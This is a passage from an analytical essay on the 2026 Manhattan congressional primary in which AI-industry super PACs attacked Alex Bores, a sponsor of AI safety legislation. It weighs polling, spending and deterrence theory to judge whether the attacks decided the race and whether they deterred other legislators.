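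Fundraising is the weaker part of this argument. Bores raised $1.2 million on his first day as a candidate, before Leading the Future named him as a target, which was about a third of the $3.65 million he had reported by June 3. The attacks probably brought in more donations, but he was never short of money.

### What the polls show

Calvin's claim about single digits is plausible, but he cited no poll. The earliest poll in the table below began on February 4, almost two months after the first ad. Bores had 9% support in that poll, so the first ads had not made him a leading candidate by then.

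Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race* identifies the sponsors of three polls from late February and early March, and its figures for them match the table. It names Public First Action as the sponsor of the poll most favorable to Bores, while Briefly's *2 Front Runners Emerge In Race To Represent UES In Congress* names Dream NYC. Both groups supported him. The table pairs each poll with the nearest reported total for Think Big's spending against Bores. The mid-May figure is the roughest because it comes from AI Directory's summary of an estimate in The Verge.

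| Dates in 2026 | Pollster and sponsor | Bores | Lasher | Schlossberg | Undecided | Attack spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feb. 4–9 | Schoen Cooperman; sponsor unconfirmed | 9% | 8% | 23% | 33% | $0.4 million |
| Feb. 22–25 | Schoen Cooperman for Leading the Future | 11% | 6% | 23% | 36% | $1–2 million |
| Feb. 26–27 | Public Policy Polling for a pro-Bores group | 20% | 19% | 18% | 30% | $1–2 million |
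| Feb. 25–Mar. 2 | GQR for Conway's campaign | 11% | 11% | 25% | 33% | $1–2 million |
| Mar. 9–13 | Hart Research; sponsor unconfirmed | 19% | 14% | 22% | 31% | $1.95 million |
| Apr. 16–22 | Honan Strategy Group; sponsor unconfirmed | 19% | 28% | 20% | 23% | $2–2.4 million |
| May 6–9 | Hart Research; sponsor unconfirmed | 21% | 20% | 17% | 28% | $2.4 million |
| May 12–14 | GQR; sponsor unconfirmed | 26% | 23% | 14% | 20%, including minor candidates | $2.4 million |
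| May 11–15 | Tavern Research; sponsor unconfirmed | 20% | 16% | 17% | 28% | $2.4 million |
| May 16–17 | Emerson College for the television station WPIX | 20% | 22% | 11% | 32% | $2.4 million |
| May 27–June 1 | Siena for AARP, voters aged 50 and over | 21% | 32% | 9% | 21% | $4.2 million |
| June 23 | Certified result | 34.9% | 38.9% | 10.9% | | $8.15 million |

The polls are too noisy to show the effect of any one ad. In two polls taken on consecutive days in late February, Bores had 11% in the one from his opponents and 20% in the one from his supporters. Public First's Brad Carson told Transformer that the smear campaign had left Bores "leading the primary", but Bores led by one point in a poll with 30% undecided.

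Comparing polls by the same firm removes some of the noise. In Hart's two polls, Bores rose from 19% in March to 21% in May, while Lasher rose from 14% to 20%. In GQR's, Bores rose from 11% to 26% and Lasher from 11% to 23%. Bores's support grew after the attacks began, but Lasher's grew about as much, and no AI group was campaigning against him. The simplest explanation is that both Assembly members gained as voters left Schlossberg or made up their minds. Alternatively, the attacks may have lifted Bores while something else lifted Lasher, possibly his February 9 endorsement from Nadler, the retiring congressman (Ballotpedia, *Micah Lasher (D) defeated Alex Bores (D)*, 2026).

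The most useful comparison for the final weeks is between the result and the Emerson poll, which a television station commissioned, according to ArcaMax. Lasher led the poll by two points, or about three excluding undecided voters, and won by four. Between the poll and the election, Think Big's spending more than tripled and Bores's supporters spent even more, yet the gap stayed almost the same. The two sides' ads may have canceled each other out, or neither may have moved many votes. The poll's margin of error was nearly five points, so the gap could really have shifted by a few points either way.

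### The case that the attacks worked

The ads could have changed the result by persuading a small share of voters. Bores would have won if 2,152 of Lasher's voters, about one in 50 of the people who voted, had chosen him instead.

The race also suited attacks on a candidate's character. Lange reported that Bores told voters he and his rivals would vote the same way 90% of the time. A Democrat who saw little policy difference between Bores and Lasher could drop Bores over Palantir without giving up anything on AI, housing or Trump. Think Big also spent about half its money after the last of these polls ended, so a late effect might not show up in them.

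The neighborhood results give this theory mixed support. Bores did best in the younger parts of the district and won Kips Bay, Hudson Yards and Midtown. If the Palantir ads had mainly turned young, left-leaning Democrats against him, he should have struggled there. On the Upper East Side, part of which Bores represented in the Assembly, Lasher won many precincts that observers had expected Bores to win.

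Television ads and mailers may have hurt Bores among older voters in his own neighborhood. But older voters were already Lasher's best group. He led by 11 points in a poll of 416 likely primary voters aged 50 and over, commissioned by AARP (2026), an advocacy organization for older Americans. According to Lange, the district also has the country's lowest share of residents aged 14 to 29 and is in the top 5% for its share of people over 80. The precinct results could therefore reflect the ads or Lasher's appeal to older Democrats.

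### Did his supporters' money hurt him?

Leading the Future could also have hurt Bores indirectly by provoking other wealthy donors to help him. Fortune (2026) reported that Bores was the underdog at first, and that the press treated him as a "cautionary tale" of a politician overwhelmed by tech money. Once Larsen and groups linked to Anthropic started helping him, his rivals could point out that he had AI and crypto backers too.

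The super PAC fight over Bores was a main theme of the June 4 debate. Izaguirre wrote that Bores was the main target and that Lasher raised the subject within moments. During one break, three of the five commercials were about Bores. In the first, Think Big claimed that he was "bought and sold" by corporate interests. The next two supported him, one using a robotic voice posing as the super PAC trying to destroy him. A viewer unfamiliar with the RAISE Act would have learned mainly that wealthy people were spending money for and against Bores.

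On primary day, a Verge reporter asked whether corporate money was a liability even when it came from the "good guys" of AI (The Verge Today, *Ai super pacs alex bores new york 12th district*, 2026). Bores's campaign had said repeatedly that it never planned to focus on AI safety and that the feuding super PACs had forced the label on him. This is only partly convincing, because Bores had released a detailed plan for regulating AI months earlier, on the morning of a candidate forum, and Lange thought he had staked his campaign on the issue.

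No one has measured how many voters the money put off. It also paid for more than twice as much advertising and other campaigning as Think Big ran against Bores, so it would have had to put off a lot of voters to do him more harm than good.

### Lasher's other advantages

Lasher was a first-term Assembly member, but he had spent two decades in New York politics. He had worked for Nadler, negotiated in Albany for the mayor's office under Michael Bloomberg, and served as chief of staff to the state attorney general and policy director to Governor Hochul. He had also run winning campaigns for other politicians since his first year of college. According to Lange, relationships and institutions matter more in the district than elsewhere. Nadler, Hochul and Bloomberg all endorsed Lasher. Bores had the backing of many labor unions and of Carolyn Maloney, who used to represent the East Side in Congress.

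Local history also favored Lasher. Nadler, from the West Side, beat Maloney in 2022 after new district lines put them in the same race, and a West Side candidate also won the 2025 primary for Manhattan borough president. In West Side Spirit's *Will NY-12's Democratic Primary Be Another Battle* (2026), the consultant Hank Sheinkopf said the district's boundaries tilted toward the West Side, where Democrats vote more heavily. He also expected several East Side candidates to split the vote there.

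The vote-splitting probably mattered less than Sheinkopf thought. Schlossberg and Chris Diep, the other candidates with East Side roots, together won 11,933 votes. But three minor candidates from the West Side won 9,626, so Lasher also lost potential votes from his neighbors. Schlossberg had also lived in Chelsea, on the West Side, in recent years. A better explanation is the West Side's larger number of committed Democrats, which long predates AI super PACs.

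A super PAC backed by Bloomberg also spent $10 million promoting Lasher, according to NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*, more than the roughly $8 million Think Big spent against Bores. Together, the two groups spent about $18 million to Lasher's benefit, while AI-focused groups supporting Bores spent about $19 million. Spending by these groups was therefore nearly even, so it is misleading to say either that $8 million beat a lone legislator or that Bores lost despite a huge financial advantage.

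Heavy spending did not guarantee votes in this race. Conway's campaign had spent $5.7 million by June 3, more than any other candidate's. Even without counting later spending, that is about $870 for each vote he received.

Many people also expected Lasher to win before most of the attack ads ran. Transformer reported in March that he was already well ahead in prediction markets, where people bet on the outcome. These odds reflect bettors' beliefs rather than votes, but they make it harder to argue that Bores was on course to win before the late attacks.

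### How much voters cared about AI

AI was Bores's best issue, but it could not have won him many votes if few voters cared about it. Blue Rose Research, a Democratic polling firm, surveyed more than 6,000 people nationwide and found that AI ranked 29th in importance out of 39 issues, though it had risen faster than any other, Rogelberg reported. In an NBC News poll in March, 57% of voters said that AI's risks outweighed its benefits. Many people evidently disliked AI but did not make it a priority when they voted.

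These were national surveys, and Manhattan Democrats may have cared more than most. But Siena Research Institute's *Special AARP New York/Siena NY-12 Poll* found that Social Security and affordability dominated older voters' concerns. Lange also doubted that fear of losing work to AI would sway a district whose residents were older, richer and better educated than those of almost any other. He thought they worried more about Trump.

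AI's low ranking helps explain why Bores did not win on the issue, but it is little evidence of what effect the attacks had. Most of Think Big's ads left AI out, so they could have swayed voters who never thought about it. AI was even less useful to Bores because the candidates agreed on it. Lasher was also a sponsor of the RAISE Act, so voters who wanted strict regulation could choose him instead.

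### Why one race cannot settle the question

No exit poll or controlled test of the ads in this race seems to have been published. A test could, for example, have sent a mailer to randomly chosen households and compared their views of Bores with those of similar households that did not receive it. Ordinary polls cannot isolate the ads' effect in this way, because nearly everyone in the district was exposed to the same campaign. Manhattan shares one television market, so no comparable part of the district went without the ads.

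If Think Big spent more because Bores was becoming a threat, his support could have risen along with the spending even if every ad hurt him. A drop in his support would not prove that the ads worked, because Bloomberg's super PAC was promoting Lasher at the same time.

"The attacks" can also mean either the ads alone, which may have lost Bores votes, or the whole effort against him, which also produced the national coverage and most of the outside money on his side. Without Leading the Future, the race would have lacked that coverage and money. Bores might then have found it easier to win, or he might have finished behind Schlossberg as a little-known Assembly member. In *New York primary could forecast future for Democrats*, Moore (2026) reported for NPR that it was unclear whether the attention had brought him closer to victory or pushed him further away. The evidence supports no firmer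 conclusion, although Lasher's victory is easier to explain without the ads than Bores's prominence is.

### How each side read the result

Leading the Future did not celebrate Bores's loss. When Axios asked about it, Vlasto said only that the group would keep backing candidates who supported a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails." Calvin took this as proof that the group knew it was not responsible. But the group had other reasons to keep quiet, since boasting would have supported Bores's story that it had set out to make an example of him, and the winner was not much of an ally.

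Others gave the group more credit. NOTUS called the result one of Leading the Future's first victories in a competitive election and a disappointment for Public First. City & State's *Micah takes Manhattan* (2026) listed OpenAI itself among the night's winners. Adam Kovacevich, whose trade group had opposed the RAISE Act, thought neither side had got what it wanted. He told Rogelberg that Public First had failed to elect a prominent champion of AI regulation, but that it was too early to call either side's strategy a complete success or failure.

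Bores told his supporters they had "made a mark that won't soon be forgotten." In a statement that Moore quotes, he said a handful of oligarchs had spent more than $10 million to make people afraid to stand up to them, but had instead learned how ready people were to push back. The filings show spending of about $8 million.

In his victory speech, with Hochul and Nadler beside him, Lasher addressed the two big AI companies that he said had taken an unusual interest in the seat. He told them, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you" on protecting children, jobs or the environment. This was good politics, since nearly all the AI groups' ads had been about his main rival. According to Rogelberg, Lasher then pledged to pursue the same agenda on AI regulation as Bores.

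## What did the campaign tell other legislators who sponsor AI safety bills?

The campaign against Bores frightened some legislators who sponsor AI safety bills, but there is little evidence that it made them give up. Leading the Future had promised to oppose such politicians across the country, but after the primary it mostly stayed out of contested races. It is harder to rule out that some legislators decided not to write bills, because they rarely announce such decisions.

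### How a group can gain from a threat it never carries out

An interest group can gain from attacking a politician even if it cares little about the race, because the attack may deter other politicians. Suppose forty state legislators are each considering a strict AI bill, and an industry group spends $8 million to defeat someone who has already passed one. If ten of the forty drop their plans as a result, the group has prevented ten bills at $800,000 each, without lobbying against any of them. If none do, it has spent the $8 million on a single seat.

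The group may not have to spend anything once legislators believe it will attack. *The Iceberg Theory of Campaign Contributions*, by the economists Chamon and Kaplan (2013), models such threats mathematically. In their model, a group can pay a candidate to support its policy, as in earlier models, but it can also threaten to fund the candidate's opponent.

In one of their examples, a group gives $2,000 to the stronger candidate in a race and threatens to give her opponent $10,000 if she refuses to support its policy. Refusing would mean losing the $2,000 and facing $10,000 in opposing money, so the group gets as much support from her as it would from a $12,000 gift without the threat. If she agrees, campaign records show only the $2,000.

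The group can use the same reserve to threaten many candidates at once. Chamon and Kaplan give the example of the US sugar industry, whose 17 political committees had about $800,000 in reserve in the 1998 election cycle. If the committees had threatened the stronger candidate in each of the 435 House races with the full amount, the threats would have totaled $348 million. Chamon and Kaplan estimate that legal limits on direct donations reduce that total to about $48 million. But those limits do not apply to independent expenditures, so a super PAC can threaten each candidate with its entire reserve.

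Such threats work only while few people defy them. Vlasto said in early 2026 that Leading the Future had $70 million in the bank, according to *The Campaign to Take Down Alex Bores Is Just the Beginning*. That was enough for seven campaigns at the $10 million the group had reportedly pledged to spend against Bores. If twenty sponsors of similar bills had run for Congress, it could not have punished them all on that scale. But state legislative races cost far less, so the same money could have threatened many more sponsors who stayed in state politics.

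The model leaves out two things that mattered in Bores's case. First, it has only one interest group, so no other group spends money to defend the candidate. A candidate's chances in the model depend on the difference between the two sides' spending, so a threat should lose its force if a rival group is willing to outspend the attacker. Second, the candidates already know that the group will carry out its threats, so the group never has to prove it.

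Leading the Future was new and had to prove itself. The legislature had passed the RAISE Act two months before the group launched, so attacking Bores could affect only who went to Congress and what other politicians did next. Because his rival Lasher had co-sponsored the same bill, much of the benefit to the group had to come from the effect on other politicians.

### What the group said it wanted, and what critics said

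Leading the Future openly threatened other politicians as well as Bores. When it named him as a target in November 2025, it promised to "aggressively oppose" politicians across the country who "play political games" with American leadership in AI, according to Politico's *Silicon Valley’s anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor*. The group did not define "political games" in that promise, but it had just applied the idea to the sponsor of a state safety bill.

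The group also offered rewards. In a statement quoted by NOTUS, it said candidates who "grasp the stakes" could expect its help spreading their message. Alongside its first ad against Bores, it put more than $700,000 behind an ad for Chris Gober, a Texas Republican who promised to ensure "America's AI dominance" but had little record on the subject. Vlasto said the Texas ad provided a contrast with Bores, whom the group wanted to portray as an "outlier." He was describing an effort to discredit Bores's views, which is a milder aim than frightening other legislators.

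Adam Billen of Encode, which supported the RAISE Act, said the group's goal was "to scare other legislators into submission" and not to end Bores's campaign. It is hard to believe that the group didn't want to end his campaign, since it went on to spend $8 million against him, and his defeat would have been a much stronger warning to other legislators than his victory.

Adam Kovacevich, whose trade group opposed the bill, gave the first part some support. He told Rogelberg that PAC strategies are "partly about sending a signal to other politicians." He understood Leading the Future's message to be that anyone who led a push for AI regulation without the industry's input would become a target. He was also interpreting the group's behavior, but he had less reason than Billen to make it look bad.

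The phrase "make an example" is harder to attribute to the group. In *Silicon Valley Is Spending $10 Million Against My Campaign*, Bores (2026) wrote that the super PAC's founders had "said publicly" that they wanted to make an example of him, but he gave no date or occasion for the remark. His campaign used almost the same sentence in a message quoted in *Consider supporting Alex Bores*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Wimbish also used the phrase, but to describe what "AI oligarchs" wanted, not to quote them.

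Politico's quotes from the group's leaders do not include these words. It is safer to treat the phrase as the Bores campaign's summary of the group's intentions than as something Moffatt or Vlasto said, though the summary may well be accurate.

### How other sponsors reacted

"A bunch of us are watching Alex's race for sure," Monique Priestley, a Democrat in Vermont's House of Representatives who was running for the state Senate, said in early 2026. Priestley was referring to a group of about 20 state legislators, including Bores, who specialize in technology and keep in regular contact. "It's terrifying," Priestley said, adding that they were all "pretty nervous."

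But Priestley also said that industry pressure had made the legislators want to help one another. They privately compared the wording of bills and warned each other about the industry's latest lines of attack. Such cooperation weakens a threat because it makes bills easier to write and defend and leaves each sponsor less isolated. Priestley spoke months before the primary, however, when nobody knew whether Bores would win or how much his defenders would spend.

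Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, was openly defiant. The White House pressed him in early 2026 to drop an AI transparency bill, according to Axios. He then criticized AI super PACs and money from "tech oligarchs" in his campaign for the state Senate, and he won his primary on the day Bores lost. He said he would continue to focus on AI if he moved to the Senate.

Fiefia's victory shows that a sponsor could defy pressure from his own party's president and still win a Republican primary. It is weaker evidence that a sponsor could withstand opposition from Leading the Future. Axios describes pressure from the White House, not a super PAC campaign against him, so he may never have faced anything like the ads against Bores.

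In New York, Leading the Future concentrated on Bores and did not target the bill's other leading supporters. Press accounts of its spending do not mention a campaign against Gounardes, the Senate sponsor. Gounardes did not become more cautious in public. He said that tech lobbyists would "lie through their teeth" to persuade legislators that having no regulation was best for technology, and he had already suggested that the sponsors might try to recover what they had conceded to Hochul. Lasher, as Bores's main rival, benefited from the group's ads, then won the seat and promised to pursue the same AI agenda.

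A legislator watching New York could reasonably have concluded that co-sponsoring an AI safety bill was safe, but that becoming its best-known champion and then running for Congress on the issue was dangerous. Even this narrow lesson could discourage legislation, because somebody has to write a bill and lead the negotiations before anyone else can sign on.

Bores claimed in his essay that a wider chilling effect had already begun. He wrote that Democratic leaders had told candidates in competitive races to avoid talking about AI. He did not name the leaders, and they could have had other reasons for the advice. Few voters ranked AI among their most important issues, so a campaign manager might have preferred to talk about prices or Trump even without an AI super PAC.

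### Did the threat stop or weaken any bills?

Leading the Future did not stop all legislation in the states where it began its work. While the ads against Bores were running, New York's legislature passed the chapter amendment with only one vote against it in the Senate. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law since those ads began. By September 2026, the governors of New York and California were both considering stricter rules.

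These examples don't rule out that the threat of an expensive campaign changed the content of bills without reducing their number. The amended New York law was much milder than the bill that had made Bores a target, and the Illinois law is broadly similar to the amended version. A legislator who feared such a campaign might still sponsor a bill but copy California's SB 53 and leave out anything like New York's ban on unreasonably risky releases.

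That pattern has other good explanations. SB 53 was already in force, large developers were already complying with it, and New York's governor had insisted on it. Copying a law that another state has tested is also less work than writing a new one. President Trump's December 2025 order threatened federal lawsuits against strict state laws, and the White House was pressing legislators like Fiefia directly. If fewer strict bills appeared in 2026 than in 2025, it would be hard to say how much of the decline a super PAC caused.

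Politico reported in June that OpenAI had begun to support more aggressive safety measures in the states and mandatory federal reviews of the most advanced models. The White House was also more interested in regulating frontier models than it had been in November 2025. A bill that passed in the summer of 2026 might therefore have succeeded because legislators had stopped fearing the industry, or because its largest companies no longer objected.

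A proper comparison would have to count frontier safety bills separately from the hundreds of state bills on deepfakes, hiring software and chatbots. It would also have to record how strict each bill was when introduced, what lawmakers later removed, and whether it passed. No one seems to have published such a comparison covering both years.

Even a perfect count would miss the bills that legislators were too afraid to introduce. If a legislator reads about Bores and decides to work on housing instead, there is no bill number, hearing or vote to record. Colleagues may assume the legislator was busy or had lost interest. The legislator has little reason to correct them, since few politicians want to admit that an ad campaign in another state scared them.

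This is also a problem for theories of political threats. If money is most effective when it is never spent, a threat could explain almost any policy an industry likes, whether or not anyone made one. Chamon and Kaplan tried to get around this by testing other predictions of their model on US House elections from 1984 to 1990. They found that, as the model predicts, political committees that gave to both parties very rarely gave to both candidates in the same race, and favored candidates who won easily. But a group might also support likely winners just to be on good terms with whoever takes office.

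For AI bills, the best evidence would come from legislators and the staff who draft their bills. They could say which proposals they abandoned, when, and why, particularly if researchers let them speak anonymously. Priestley's group of 20 would be an obvious place to start.

### Leading the Future after the primary

Within days of Bores's defeat, Politico reported that the industry's super PACs had lost their "fear factor." A person familiar with Leading the Future's strategy said the group was unlikely to attack another candidate as heavily. If other politicians believed this, it weakened the threat more than any interpretation of the election result did, because a threat depends on what they expect the group to do next.

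Most of Politico's other evidence came from people with a stake in the answer. Nathan Calvin of Encode said that Leading the Future had entered the race as "a genuinely frightening force" but that politicians no longer seemed particularly afraid of it. Brad Carson of Public First called the result a "tactical defeat" and a "strategic victory" because it showed how much money AI safety supporters could raise. Kovacevich dismissed this as spin, saying "You only need to spin when you don't succeed."

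Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI who was about to join OpenAI, made a less predictable criticism. He wrote that it wasn't "crazy to argue" that Leading the Future should have supported Bores, since Lasher favored a moratorium on data centers and might prove worse for the industry. If that is right, the group chose its target to send a message and gave too little thought to who would take the seat.

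Leading the Future still had money for more attacks. Axios reported in July that it had $31 million available and that the biggest spending might be still to come. By late October it had spent only $7.4 million on general-election races and had $34 million on hand, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of figures from The Intercept. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), the original Intercept analysis, found that only 5% of direct spending by AI super PACs had gone to contested general-election races. Sledge suggested that the fight over Bores may have pushed the industry out of public view.

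Observers told Sledge that the networks had recognized how unpopular AI had become. Rick Claypool of the watchdog group Public Citizen said that the companies had underestimated how much the public despised data center construction. Guardrails Alliance, which had supported Bores, commissioned a poll of more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio. About three-quarters said they would be less likely to support a candidate they knew had received help from an AI super PAC. Guardrails Alliance wanted that answer, and most voters never learn who paid for an ad, but the result would still worry a candidate deciding whether to welcome such help.

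The spending pattern alone does not prove that the threat failed. In the iceberg model, a special-interest group gives money to likely winners and holds it back in close races, where the threat of funding either candidate is enough to influence both. A group might therefore spend mainly on safe seats whether candidates feared its reserve or it had become afraid to spend in close races.

The difference is that politicians had already defied Leading the Future. Lasher had campaigned on AI safety and was about to enter Congress, and Carson was openly inviting the group to fight again over Manny Rutinel, a Colorado candidate who favored regulation. In the model, a group defied in this way would have to spend its reserve against the politicians who defied it. Leading the Future instead spent the most in the general election on supporting a friendly candidate, Senator Darline Graham of South Carolina.

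*AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Graham lost after two affiliates of the network spent $4.8 million to help her, and that her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline." Stan also reported that Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million. Citation Needed reports that the network's newest affiliate, Building the Future, promoted data centers and did not start advertising until mid-October.

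Other assessments after the election were similar. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) said that the groups favoring faster AI development had struggled to turn their money into victories. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that most of the money from the AI and cryptocurrency industries in competitive races had gone to losing candidates. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said before the vote that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

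These losses are only moderate evidence of a backlash against AI money. Democrats won control of Congress, so many Republicans would have lost regardless of who supported them. In the closest races, most Republicans backed by either AI network did lose. The results matter more for the group's reputation, because a politician deciding whether to fear a super PAC is likely to notice that it lost its largest contested race and may not consider why.

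The cryptocurrency industry's results may have hurt Leading the Future's reputation too. Leading the Future drew both its strategy and Vlasto from the industry's super PAC, Fairshake, which claimed credit for Senator Sherrod Brown's defeat in 2024. Billen said in early 2026 that the crypto campaign had "scared all Democrats into submission." CNBC noted that a major bill on stablecoins, digital currencies tied to assets such as the dollar, became law after that election.

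In November 2026, Brown won back a Senate seat although the crypto industry had spent $64 million to stop him. White argued that much of the crypto PACs' influence came from lawmakers' fear of their dominance, which had now diminished. White was writing about crypto, but Brown's return probably also makes threats modeled on Fairshake's success somewhat less effective, because he was the best-known candidate Fairshake had helped defeat.

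Bores had expected the comparison to fail for a different reason. Most people outside the crypto industry do not think about crypto, he said, but "everybody is thinking about AI." If voters know little about an issue, a politician can give in to an industry's demands without losing much support. That is harder when voters are angry about data centers and worried about their jobs.

### Can other sponsors expect the same help?

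Public First tried to send sponsors the opposite message. Carson told NOTUS that the group wanted candidates to know they did not need to fear a "Death Star" arriving to destroy them for engaging with AI policy. Kovacevich interpreted its spending as a promise that politicians who led on AI regulation would have political support. The roughly $19 million that AI-focused groups spent to support Bores made that promise believable, at least for a prominent candidate.

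Bores still lost, so the money offered a sponsor a realistic chance of winning but no guarantee. CNBC reported after the primary that Public First had backed candidates in 11 races and that all except Bores had won. But a network can build such a record by choosing candidates who are already likely to win. White made this criticism of Fairshake, which had backed the winner in all 74 of its races with a clear or likely favorite but in only 10 of 18 competitive ones. CNBC does not say how many of Public First's 11 races were close.

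The help was also spread very unevenly. Jobs and Democracy PAC had spent most of its money for candidates on Bores. Carson said Public First planned to spend in 50 to 60 races by the end of the midterms, but it had put only $1.1 million into the general election by October 26, according to Bot Mutiny. A state legislator in Vermont or Utah could not count on millions of dollars in support if an industry group attacked.

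Not every AI bill would attract the same defenders. Anthropic, for example, had preferred rules focused on transparency. If a legislator tried to ban risky releases, or to regulate something that Anthropic's employees and other donors cared less about, Leading the Future might still attack and nobody might pay for a defense. The help also exposes a candidate to criticism. Bores's rivals accused him of serving one group of AI donors against another.

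### What Bores did next

Bores continued to work on AI policy. On September 15, 2026, he and his former chief of staff, Anna Myers, launched a nonprofit called Who Decides (Gioino, 2026, *'Give the American people a say in how AI develops'*). The group had raised $10 million and hoped to raise another $20 million in 2027, ahead of the next presidential election.

The group plans to work in 11 battleground states through organizations already active there. Bores wants to help groups that Democrats trust develop their own positions on AI and then agree on "a shared floor of an agenda." He compared this with the coalition of 55 organizations behind the RAISE Act, whose members had interests ranging from AI policy to chatbots in schools. He said he wished he could match Leading the Future's spending but did not expect to.

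The new nonprofit gives state sponsors support that super PAC ads cannot. A legislator needs groups that will testify, answer colleagues' questions and keep working on a bill between elections. The nonprofit could help with that even in states where no AI super PAC spends money, although in September it was too new to have changed any votes.

Other politicians do not seem to be avoiding Bores since his defeat. He told Gioino that seven major presidential candidates had contacted him since the primary, and that 16 members of Congress had done so in the week after a resignation at Anthropic drew new attention to AI safety. All were Democrats. Contacting Bores in private carries little political risk, so these contacts are weaker evidence that politicians have lost their fear than 16 new sponsors of a strict AI bill would be.
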